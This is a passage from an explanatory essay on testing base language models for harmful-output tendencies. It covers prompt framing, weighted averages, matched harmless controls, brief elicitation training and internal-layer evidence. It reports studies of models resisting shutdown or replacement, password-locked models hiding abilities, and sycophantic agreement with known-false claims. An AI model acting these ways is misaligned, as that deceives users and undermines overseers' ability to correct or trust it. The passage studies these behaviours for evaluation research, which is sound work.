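Even without a prompt, a model needs some input to start generating text. *RealToxicityPrompts* started GPT-2 with the marker that separates documents in its training text, and GPT-1 with a full stop. The 33% it reports for GPT-2 with no prompt is the chance of at least one toxic text in 25, which corresponds to about 1.6% of individual texts. The paper also tested CTRL, a model trained to accept a label for the kind of text it should write. Given only a label, CTRL produced considerably milder worst outputs with the Wikipedia label than with the label for general web text. When CTRL was given a toxic half-sentence to continue, the label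 made little difference, and the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 82% with the Wikipedia label and 85% with the web label.

Given an empty prompt, a base model mostly reproduces the mix of documents it trained on. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compared text that models wrote from an empty prompt with text that continued a real document, and concluded that the former reflected the pretraining data more directly. The rate of harmful text from an empty prompt therefore roughly estimates how common such text was in training. If a developer doubled the training text by adding only recipes and software manuals, this rate would fall by about half, even if the model continued every hostile forum thread as before.

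A model's default output can differ a lot from what it writes when a prompt asks for something. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 post-trained models short openings with no clear topic, such as "Actually," without the usual chat format. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, while Llama models most often wrote literary text. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of the samples, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests.

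The topics a base model tends to write about from an empty prompt are a poor guide to its behaviour with other prompts. A model that almost never wrote abuse from an empty prompt could still write it in most of its continuations of hostile threads, and users rarely start from an empty prompt. These habits are still real features of the model, and some might call them the nearest thing it has to a natural disposition.

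### An average over frames

Another way to get a single figure is to measure the rate in many frames and take an average. With w for the weight of each frame and r for the rate of harmful text in it:

average rate = Σ w(f) × r(f), summed over the frames f

The weights add up to 1, and somebody has to choose them. Here are models A and B again, with two sets of weights:

| Frame | Model A | Model B | First weights | Second weights |
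|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | 2% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Forum thread | 40% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Villain's speech | 95% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the first weights, model A averages 12% and model B 14%. With the second, model A averages 60% and model B 38%. Model A looks slightly safer than model B under the first weights and much more dangerous under the second, although neither model has changed.

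Small changes in the weights can also reverse the models' order. Suppose a tester reduces the share of chat transcripts in the first weights from 80% to 74%, with three forum threads for every villain's speech. Model A's average is then 15.5% and model B's is 15.2%. Two evaluators who both described their test as "mainly chat" could reasonably disagree about which model was safer.

Giving every frame the same weight still involves a choice, because the average depends on how the tester divides text into frames. Equal weights produce averages of 46% and 30% here only because the tester counted all fiction as one frame and all forums as another. Splitting chat transcripts into customer service, tutoring and medical advice would give them three shares of the weight instead of one.

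An average also doesn't show how the rate varies across frames. A third model that wrote threats in 12% of its continuations in every frame would have the same average as model A under the first weights, but only the third model would clearly have a single disposition.

Averages are still useful when the frames are much alike. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measured whether base models had picked up a liking for a particular animal. Because base models don't reliably answer questions, the researchers wrote unfinished first-person sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the", and read the probability of the animal's name as the next word. They averaged this probability over 50 openings, with separate sets of openings for training and for the final test. The openings are different wordings of one frame, so the average measures how likely the model makes it that someone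 naming a favourite animal will name this one.

A developer who knows how people will use a model can also take the weights from that use. The first set of weights may be about right for a company that plans to run a customer chat service, while a company that sells a tool for novelists might prefer the second. Each company's average would then predict how much threatening text its users will see. But the two companies would get different averages for the same base model, so the averages describe the model together with its users.

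If one model has a higher rate than another in every frame, any weighted average will also rank it higher, so the choice of weights doesn't affect the order. This was true of the three versions of GPT-2. A ranking that holds in every frame is therefore more informative than an average, but models A and B have no such ranking.

### The assistant frame

A chat with an assistant is the best candidate for a standard frame in which to measure a base model, because developers usually go on to train the model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues' choice of prompts therefore makes sense. But this reason depends on what the developers plan to do next, and the base model has had no training that makes the replies it writes for an assistant more its own than the lines it writes for a pharmacist in a novel.

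Knowing how often a base model writes threats as an assistant doesn't allow us to calculate how often it writes them as anyone else. This makes the assistant role a less useful standard than the standard pressure for boiling points, though both are conventions. If we know water's boiling point at one pressure, we can use some physics to calculate its boiling point at others.

The assistant frame can also take different forms. Pythia's two very different refusal rates both came from prompts that labelled it as an assistant. A convention would have to specify the exact introduction, labels and layout, because a different choice could change the results greatly.

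Even for a developer who only wants to predict how the finished assistant will behave, the base model's figures are not a dependable guide. In Tice and colleagues' table, the base model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI made more misaligned choices than the ordinary base model (51% against 45%), but after identical post-training it made fewer (27% against 35%). The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to target in post-training. The base model's figures were still some guide, since the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI kept its lead after post-training.

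Post-training may also change the assistant character itself. The results in *The Assistant Axis* suggest that the assistant becomes an AI only during post-training, so a tester who measures "the assistant" in a base model may be measuring a character such as a therapist or a consultant.

Newer base models may also have been trained on earlier chatbots' output, a possibility that *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises for Llama. This could make the assistant frame, but not the other frames, a better guide to how the finished product behaves.

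### Whether training could produce one

Base models lack a single disposition because they are trained to predict text by very different people. This need not be true of every language model. A model trained only on the letters of one even-tempered woman would be unlikely to write threats however the prompt was framed, though nobody could be sure what it would do with a prompt that looked nothing like her letters.

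Training on varied text discourages a base model from producing harmful text at one stable rate, because the training objective rewards the model for matching each kind of text. If villains in the training novels make threats in 60% of their speeches and the model's villains do so less often, further training on those novels would push the model's rate up towards 60%.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tries to build one particular character into a model without giving up the others. The researchers wrote a constitution, a set of principles for the character, and had a language model write first-person reflections that follow it. They inserted these into about 10% of the training documents, split evenly by amount of text between harmful and harmless ones. Each reflection comments on the document up to that point and averages 53 tokens. A special assistant marker precedes it to show that the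 speaker has changed.

The model trains on the document and the reflection but not on predicting the marker, so it learns what this character would say after the marker but not when to introduce the character. The method doesn't stop the model from writing the villain's threat in a novel with no marker. The researchers describe the result as one desired persona among many, so even if the method succeeded completely, the base model would have a reliable character but still lack a single disposition.

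The researchers tested the character's values only after post-training. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, the model that saw reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. A model that saw the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining did no better than the ordinary one. Smaller models trained on a fifth as much text improved by only about 2 points when they saw reflections throughout pretraining, which suggests that the method needs larger models and more training text.

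The benefit on these dilemmas depended on what the researchers call persona binding, which means using post-training to connect the assistant with the character from pretraining. They did this by writing the example answers in that character's style. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, most of the extra benefit disappeared. The character was presumably still in the base model, but the finished assistant no longer responded as that character.

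One tendency does seem to survive a change of frame. When the researchers tested the finished models with an ordinary assistant label instead of the special marker, all the models became much easier to trick into answering harmful requests, but their choices in the moral dilemmas hardly changed. The speaker was an assistant in both cases, so those choices were stable across two ways of introducing the same character.

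They also left the harmful documents out of the loss, so that a small model learned to write the reflections without learning to predict the harmful text they commented on. It followed the constitution little better than an ordinary model. Learning to predict the harmful voices seems to have helped the model learn the good one, which would count against trying to get a single disposition by removing all the others.

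Post-training can do more to spread a preference beyond one character. In Nguyen's coin-flip test, many post-trained models favoured harmless tasks even when predicting the user's words, whereas most base models had no such preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of chat answers, one marked as better. It never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, whose training pairs compared stronger and weaker reasoning. Nguyen found that later training could also reverse the preference, as it did in a Llama model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Whether a network acquires a preference that affects more than one speaker's words thus depends on what its developers train it to prefer.

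## Tests that tell the explanations apart

One continuation rarely shows why a base model did or didn't write harmful text. A tester can separate the possible explanations in five steps, changing one part of the test at a time. The example is again a request for a working method for making a poison, although a real tester might substitute safer questions about the relevant chemistry.

Before starting, the tester needs a way to sort the continuations by whether the speaker refuses, the speaker attempts a method, or the text turns to something else. An expert in the subject then checks which of the attempted methods would work.

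### Change the frame and keep the task

The tester puts the same request into a textbook, a chat transcript, a forum thread and a novel. If the model reliably gives a working method in one of them, and the prompt didn't supply it, a lack of knowledge can't explain why the model fails in the others.

Smaller changes can test whether a character is responsible. The tester could rewrite only what the next poster in the forum thread said earlier about gardening, so that he sounds patient in one version and spiteful in the other, without mentioning poison in either. If the model has him give a method much more often in one version, the wording of the request can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both.

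*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, varied prompts in this way on a large scale. The study tested 23 post-trained models in 11 settings where a model could do something its users wouldn't want, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the model down. It set 12 features of each setting randomly and independently, including whether the model faced replacement, how much irrelevant material there was, and the date. From over 600,000 samples, it estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of bad behaviour (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Odds are more informative than percentage points here because rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by only 1.2.

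Setting features at random avoids testing every combination, but it requires assuming that each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other features are. This assumption is risky for a base model. In the earlier example of a careful assistant and a reckless poster, each added line was equally good evidence for the assistant, yet a line multiplied the odds of a refusal by anything from about two to about six, depending on what came before it.

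Choosing the frames after looking at the results can also mislead, a mistake that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose a tester tries 40 forum threads, draws 20 continuations of each, and keeps the thread with the most abuse. If the true rate is 10% in every thread, the chosen thread will probably show 25% or more by chance. The tester then deletes an insult from that thread, samples again and gets about 10%. The rate would have fallen even with the insult left in, so the drop doesn't show that the insult caused the abuse. The tester can avoid this error by choosing the frames in advance or by drawing fresh samples from both versions of the thread.

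### Change the difficulty and keep the frame

Next, the tester keeps the frame fixed and makes the tasks harder, perhaps moving from two-step methods to ten-step ones. If ability is the limit, the speaker should keep attempting the tasks, but a smaller share of the attempts should work as the tasks get harder. A speaker who refuses on principle should refuse even the two-step methods that the model could easily write.

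Harder harmful requests also tend to be more dangerous. A harder question about poisons is usually more specific and more alarming, so a cautious speaker may refuse it more often for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Making a question harder can also change the kind of document the prompt resembles without the tester noticing, because an easy question reads like school homework and a hard one like a research paper.

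### Pair each harmful task with a harmless one

Pairing the harmful request at each level of difficulty with an equally difficult harmless one helps with both problems. The request about the poison might be paired with one about preparing a dye that takes as many steps, involves the same sort of calculation and requires equally obscure facts. The tester words the two requests as similarly as possible and puts them in the same frames.

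If the model fails at both the dye task and the poison task, the failure isn't evidence that it is cautious about harm. If it refuses both equally often, the refusals are probably a stock phrase or a sign that the model has lost track of the request. If it succeeds at the dye task but not the poison task, we can rule out both a general weakness in chemistry and a prompt that the model can't follow.

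A model that passes the harmless controls but fails the harmful tasks may lack facts about poisons, so this result alone doesn't show reluctance. The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* kept their other abilities, so they could have passed many harmless controls and still failed the harmful tasks for lack of knowledge. The tester needs to check whether the failures are refusals, which suggest reluctance, or wrong methods, which suggest missing knowledge.

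Well-matched pairs are also hard to make. Experts can rate the difficulty of each task, or the tester can run both tasks on a different model that never refuses. Even then, a dye recipe may be easier for a language model than the task it is paired with, because more people have published it. The tester should therefore use many pairs, since a single pair is weak evidence.

### Read the probabilities as well as the samples

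A model's replies depend on the decoding rule, and greedy decoding can make a 45% chance of refusing look like 0% or 100%. The tester can avoid this by directly measuring the probability that a reply opens with a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured this probability in five models and found that harmful fine-tuning cut it from a range of 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

The tester can look for knowledge that a refusal may hide by using Hu and Levy's approach again and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a correct and an incorrect next step. If those probabilities didn't depend on the chemistry, the correct step would get the higher one in about 50 of 100 pairs, and the count would nearly always fall between 40 and 60. If a model refuses every request but gives the correct step the higher probability in 88 pairs, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for its refusals.

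Neither reading is conclusive, because a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" can still go on to help, and a model can score well on the pairs without being able to write a working recipe.

### Train briefly and retest

Finally, the tester trains the model on a few examples of the task and tests it on new ones. If the model already had the ability, a little training should be enough for the model to show it.

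An improvement alone can't tell us whether the training brought out an ability or taught one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can start from identical scores, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much the model had to absorb along the way:

excess description length = Σᵢ (lossᵢ − final loss)

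Here lossᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, and the final loss is the trained model's average loss on fresh examples. Suppose two models start at a loss of 2.5 bits and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. One stays at 2.5 for five examples and then drops to 0.5, so its total excess is 5 × 2 = 10 bits. The other falls steadily, with an average excess of 1 bit per example, so its total is about 1,000 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already.

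That paper develops the idea with proofs and toy models. A related experimental study, *Bits That Count*, found that a few bits of information, often from a single example, could be enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance when it already had the ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

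A fast improvement may still mean only that the model has learned the format of the answers. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the format can itself produce an early jump in performance. Training the model first on harmless tasks in the same format would control for this. Training can also change willingness along with skill, as the fall in refusals after harmful fine-tuning shows. The tester should therefore check whether a larger share of attempts succeed or the model just makes more of them.

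There is also no sharp line between knowing something and not knowing it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) taught models the code numbers of medical terms and found that they learned a pairing more accurately if they already had some latent knowledge of it. A model that picks up a dangerous fact quickly may already have partly known it.

If the model doesn't improve, the training may have been too weak. Researchers can check this with models that have a known hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained models to show some abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used such models to compare ways of bringing out hidden abilities. If brief training unlocks such a model but doesn't improve the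 base model under test, the base model's failure is much better evidence that it lacks the ability. It still isn't proof, because an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that pretraining left hard to reach.

### Two invented models

Suppose a tester runs the procedure on two base models, with 100 sampled continuations for each figure. All of these numbers are invented:

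| Task and frame | Model A: works | Model A: refuses | Model B: works | Model B: refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, textbook | 62% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Harmful, textbook | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless, chat | 58% | 2% | 57% | 2% |
| Harmful, chat | 3% | 94% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful, chat, after brief training | 57% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Model B also failed the harmful task every time it was framed as a forum thread or a novel, nearly always by giving a method that wouldn't work. Model A chose the correct step over an incorrect one in 88 of 100 pairs, and model B did so in 52. The same brief training raised a password-locked model's success rate from 2% to 55%.

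Model A can give a working method, as long as the textbook prompt didn't contain one, so its refusals in the chat transcript aren't true reports of inability. Moving from the textbook to the chat cuts the odds of a working answer by a factor of almost 50 for the harmful task but only about 1.2 for the harmless one, so the chat frame alone doesn't explain the drop. Three of the six chat replies that didn't refuse contained a working method. Six replies are too few to show much, but the result fits the view that the frame changed how often the speaker attempted an answer and not how good the attempts were.

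The figures don't show whether the refusals come from a careful character or from a phrase that often follows harmful requests in chat transcripts. The tester could look at what else the same speaker does, such as whether it refuses an unrelated request for help with a burglary. We also don't know whether model A recites the method or composes it, or whether an assistant built from it would still refuse.

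Model B probably lacks the specific knowledge. It can handle chemistry of similar difficulty, so a general weakness doesn't explain the failures, and it almost never refuses, so caution doesn't either. A character might give a false method on purpose, but this is unlikely to happen in all four of the textbook, chat, forum and novel, and it wouldn't explain the chance-level score on the pairs of steps. Training succeeded on the password-locked model, which makes a hidden ability in Model B even less plausible.

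Even so, no successes in 400 attempts before training is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.7%, which could matter to someone who can sample thousands of times and recognise a working method. Longer training might teach model B the missing facts, or a search tool might supply them. Its willingness could then become a problem, because in the chat frame its speakers attempt the harmful task far more often than model A's do. A tester would judge model A safer by counting only refusals, but model B safer by counting only working methods.

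### Too much or too little of a tendency

The example keeps ability and willingness apart by comparing cells in a table. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do it with a formula. They start from a standard model of test results, in which more ability always helps:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success depends on θ − b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

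A propensity doesn't work like this, because a question may require neither too much of it nor too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15. Someone who is too cautious takes the $10, and someone who is too reckless goes for the $500. They therefore give each question a band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and θ now stands for the strength of the propensity:

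P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

The first σ penalises having too little of the propensity, and the second penalises having too much. The researchers set a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)², where r is half the width of the band. These values make success certain in the middle of the band and roughly 50% likely at its edges, however narrow the band is.

With a band from −2 to 2 and a = 1, the chance of success is 100% at θ = 0, 54% at θ = 2, 17% at θ = 3 and 4% at θ = 4. For an ability question with a difficulty of 2, the chance would instead rise from 50% at θ = 2 to 73% at θ = 3 and 88% at θ = 4. If the upper limit of the band goes to infinity, so that no value of θ is too high, the second formula becomes the first.

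To measure propensities, the researchers wrote 1,412 questions about four of them: preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They made the questions easy because most failures on an ordinary test have little to do with the propensity, which makes its effect hard to detect. If a model can easily tell that $500 is more than $400 and still picks badly, bias is a better explanation than inability. In a test for harmful text, matched harmless tasks similarly show whether ability was the obstacle.

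The researchers then tested whether propensities helped predict results on other questions. They trained a statistical predictor to estimate which questions a model would get right, using ratings of the abilities each question required, and then added ratings of the propensities. They scored the predictor by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage, adding the readiness to overreach raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69.

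They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure propensities. When the predictor was tested on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.0068). When it had trained on questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The improvement on new benchmarks is probably real but small, and it might come from more information about each question, whatever that information describes. The preference for red or blue would have been a useful check on this, but the researchers left it out of that comparison.

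The twelve models whose propensities the researchers measured had all been through instruction or reasoning training, so none was a base model. The researchers shifted these propensities with instructions such as a "strong preference for certainty and avoiding risk", which most models followed closely. A base model might respond to the same words by writing as a cautious person, and θ would then describe that person. The formula assigns one θ to each test-taker, so the tester would have to estimate a base model's θ separately in each frame.

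### Evidence from inside the model

The tests so far examine only the model's prompts and outputs. Language models build up each prediction through a series of layers, and researchers can also examine the layers in the middle. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to its activity at an earlier layer. The result indicates which answer the model would have favoured if it had stopped at that layer.

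Researchers tested eight pretrained models and three instruction-trained ones on 14 sets of classification questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The prompts contained up to 40 solved examples, and in some versions all the answers were wrong in a consistent way. After these false examples, the middle layers often gave better answers than the final output. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, scored 37% when run normally and 48% with its later layers switched off. After correct examples, switching them off made little difference (66% against 64%).

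Attention heads are components that carry information forward from earlier in the text. A few heads in the later layers copied the false answers, which caused part of the damage. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J narrowed the gap between the correct and false prompts by an average of 39%.

The result is evidence that imitation explains part of the drop, as it did when Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. But GPT-J's middle layers didn't fully encode the correct answers, since 48% is far below the 66% the model scored after correct examples. The effect was much smaller in GPT-NeoX, a larger base model, where switching off the later layers raised the score only from 45% to 46%.

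A later paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), complicates this picture. The researchers gave seven models, three of them base models, multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. The researchers also examined the layers of an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The model came to favour the correct answer around layers 16 to 19 when the question didn't include the user's opinion. When it did, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer, so there was no better answer in the middle layers to recover.

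*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that the middle-layer peak shrank from 127% in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to zero in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other evidence suggested that models still registered the error. In twelve models, many of the same attention heads responded to false statements both when the model judged a statement and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing these heads in the small Gemma model raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). A tester who finds no better answer in the middle layers therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

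Internal signs of recognising harm have a similar weakness. *HARC* (2026) reports that in a Llama and a Qwen model, the directions for recognising harm and for refusing separate in certain layers. A model may therefore recognise that a request is harmful without going on to refuse it. For now, evidence from inside a model is most useful when it agrees with the results of changing the prompt.

### Answers about conduct and conduct itself

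Many tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an AI agent would behave. An agent is a language model connected to software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. Predicting an agent's behaviour from the answers requires assuming that the agent would do what the model said it would, and that its behaviour in the situations described would carry over to the many others it might meet.

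They focus on whether a model's answers to a questionnaire predict what it would do as an agent. A questionnaire might say in one sentence that the company will replace the model tomorrow, then ask whether it would copy itself. An agent might have to infer the replacement from an email about a software update, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It can also use tools and act over many steps, rather than choose between two options. They cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, though they acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary.

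The model could reliably predict its own conduct only if it knew how it would act and reported this accurately. A base model has little opportunity to learn to do this, because its pretraining text contains no record of its own behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that if the model is playing a character, the character may not know what the model would do, or may lie about it.

The objection has most force against tests like the one by Tice and colleagues, in which a base model chooses what an AI would do in a dilemma. Those choices show how the model predicts an AI character will answer, and a tester would need separate evidence about what the same model does with real tools. The objection is weaker when a base model writes an insult, because the insult is already the harm that a website owner wants to prevent.

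Interpreting an agent's actions requires psychological assumptions. If a model deletes a message about its own replacement, calling this self-preservation assumes that it understood the message, knew what deleting it would do, and deleted it for that reason. Without those assumptions, the deletion could be a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether the bad action would achieve its apparent purpose and found that this had little effect. They took this as some evidence that the models responded less to consequences than to the more prominent parts of the story. But they didn't know whether the models had noticed the difference, and they acknowledged having no explicit account of what the models believed or wanted.

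With a base model, the tester also has to say whether the beliefs and reasons belong to the model or to the character it is writing. For example, a transcript can make clear that the AI character hasn't read the message about its replacement. If the character resists shutdown as often as when it has read it, a wish to avoid being replaced can't be the character's motive, and the model may be continuing a familiar type of story.

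### What a report on a base model should state

Model A refuses 94% of harmful requests in one frame, but that figure is badly misleading about its behavior in another. Testers should therefore report the full text of each frame, including the speaker labels and any introduction, and whether they chose the frames before seeing results. They should list the refusal rate for each frame separately, because an average depends on how much weight each frame gets.

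A report of how often a model produces harmful text should include the temperature, any rule that excluded unlikely tokens, and the number of samples. It should also name the kind of harm. If the text gives instructions, readers need to know whether anyone checked that they would work. For a hostile statement, they need to know which speaker made it and how the surrounding text presented it.

Finally, each harmful task needs the result for its matched harmless control, in the same frame and with the same decoding. For model A, a fair summary would be that it wrote a working method for the poison in 60 of 100 textbook continuations and 3 of 100 chat continuations, and refused the request in 94 of the chats. For a dye of similar difficulty, it wrote a working method in 62 of 100 textbook continuations and 58 of 100 chat continuations. All samples were drawn at a temperature of 1 with no tokens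 excluded.
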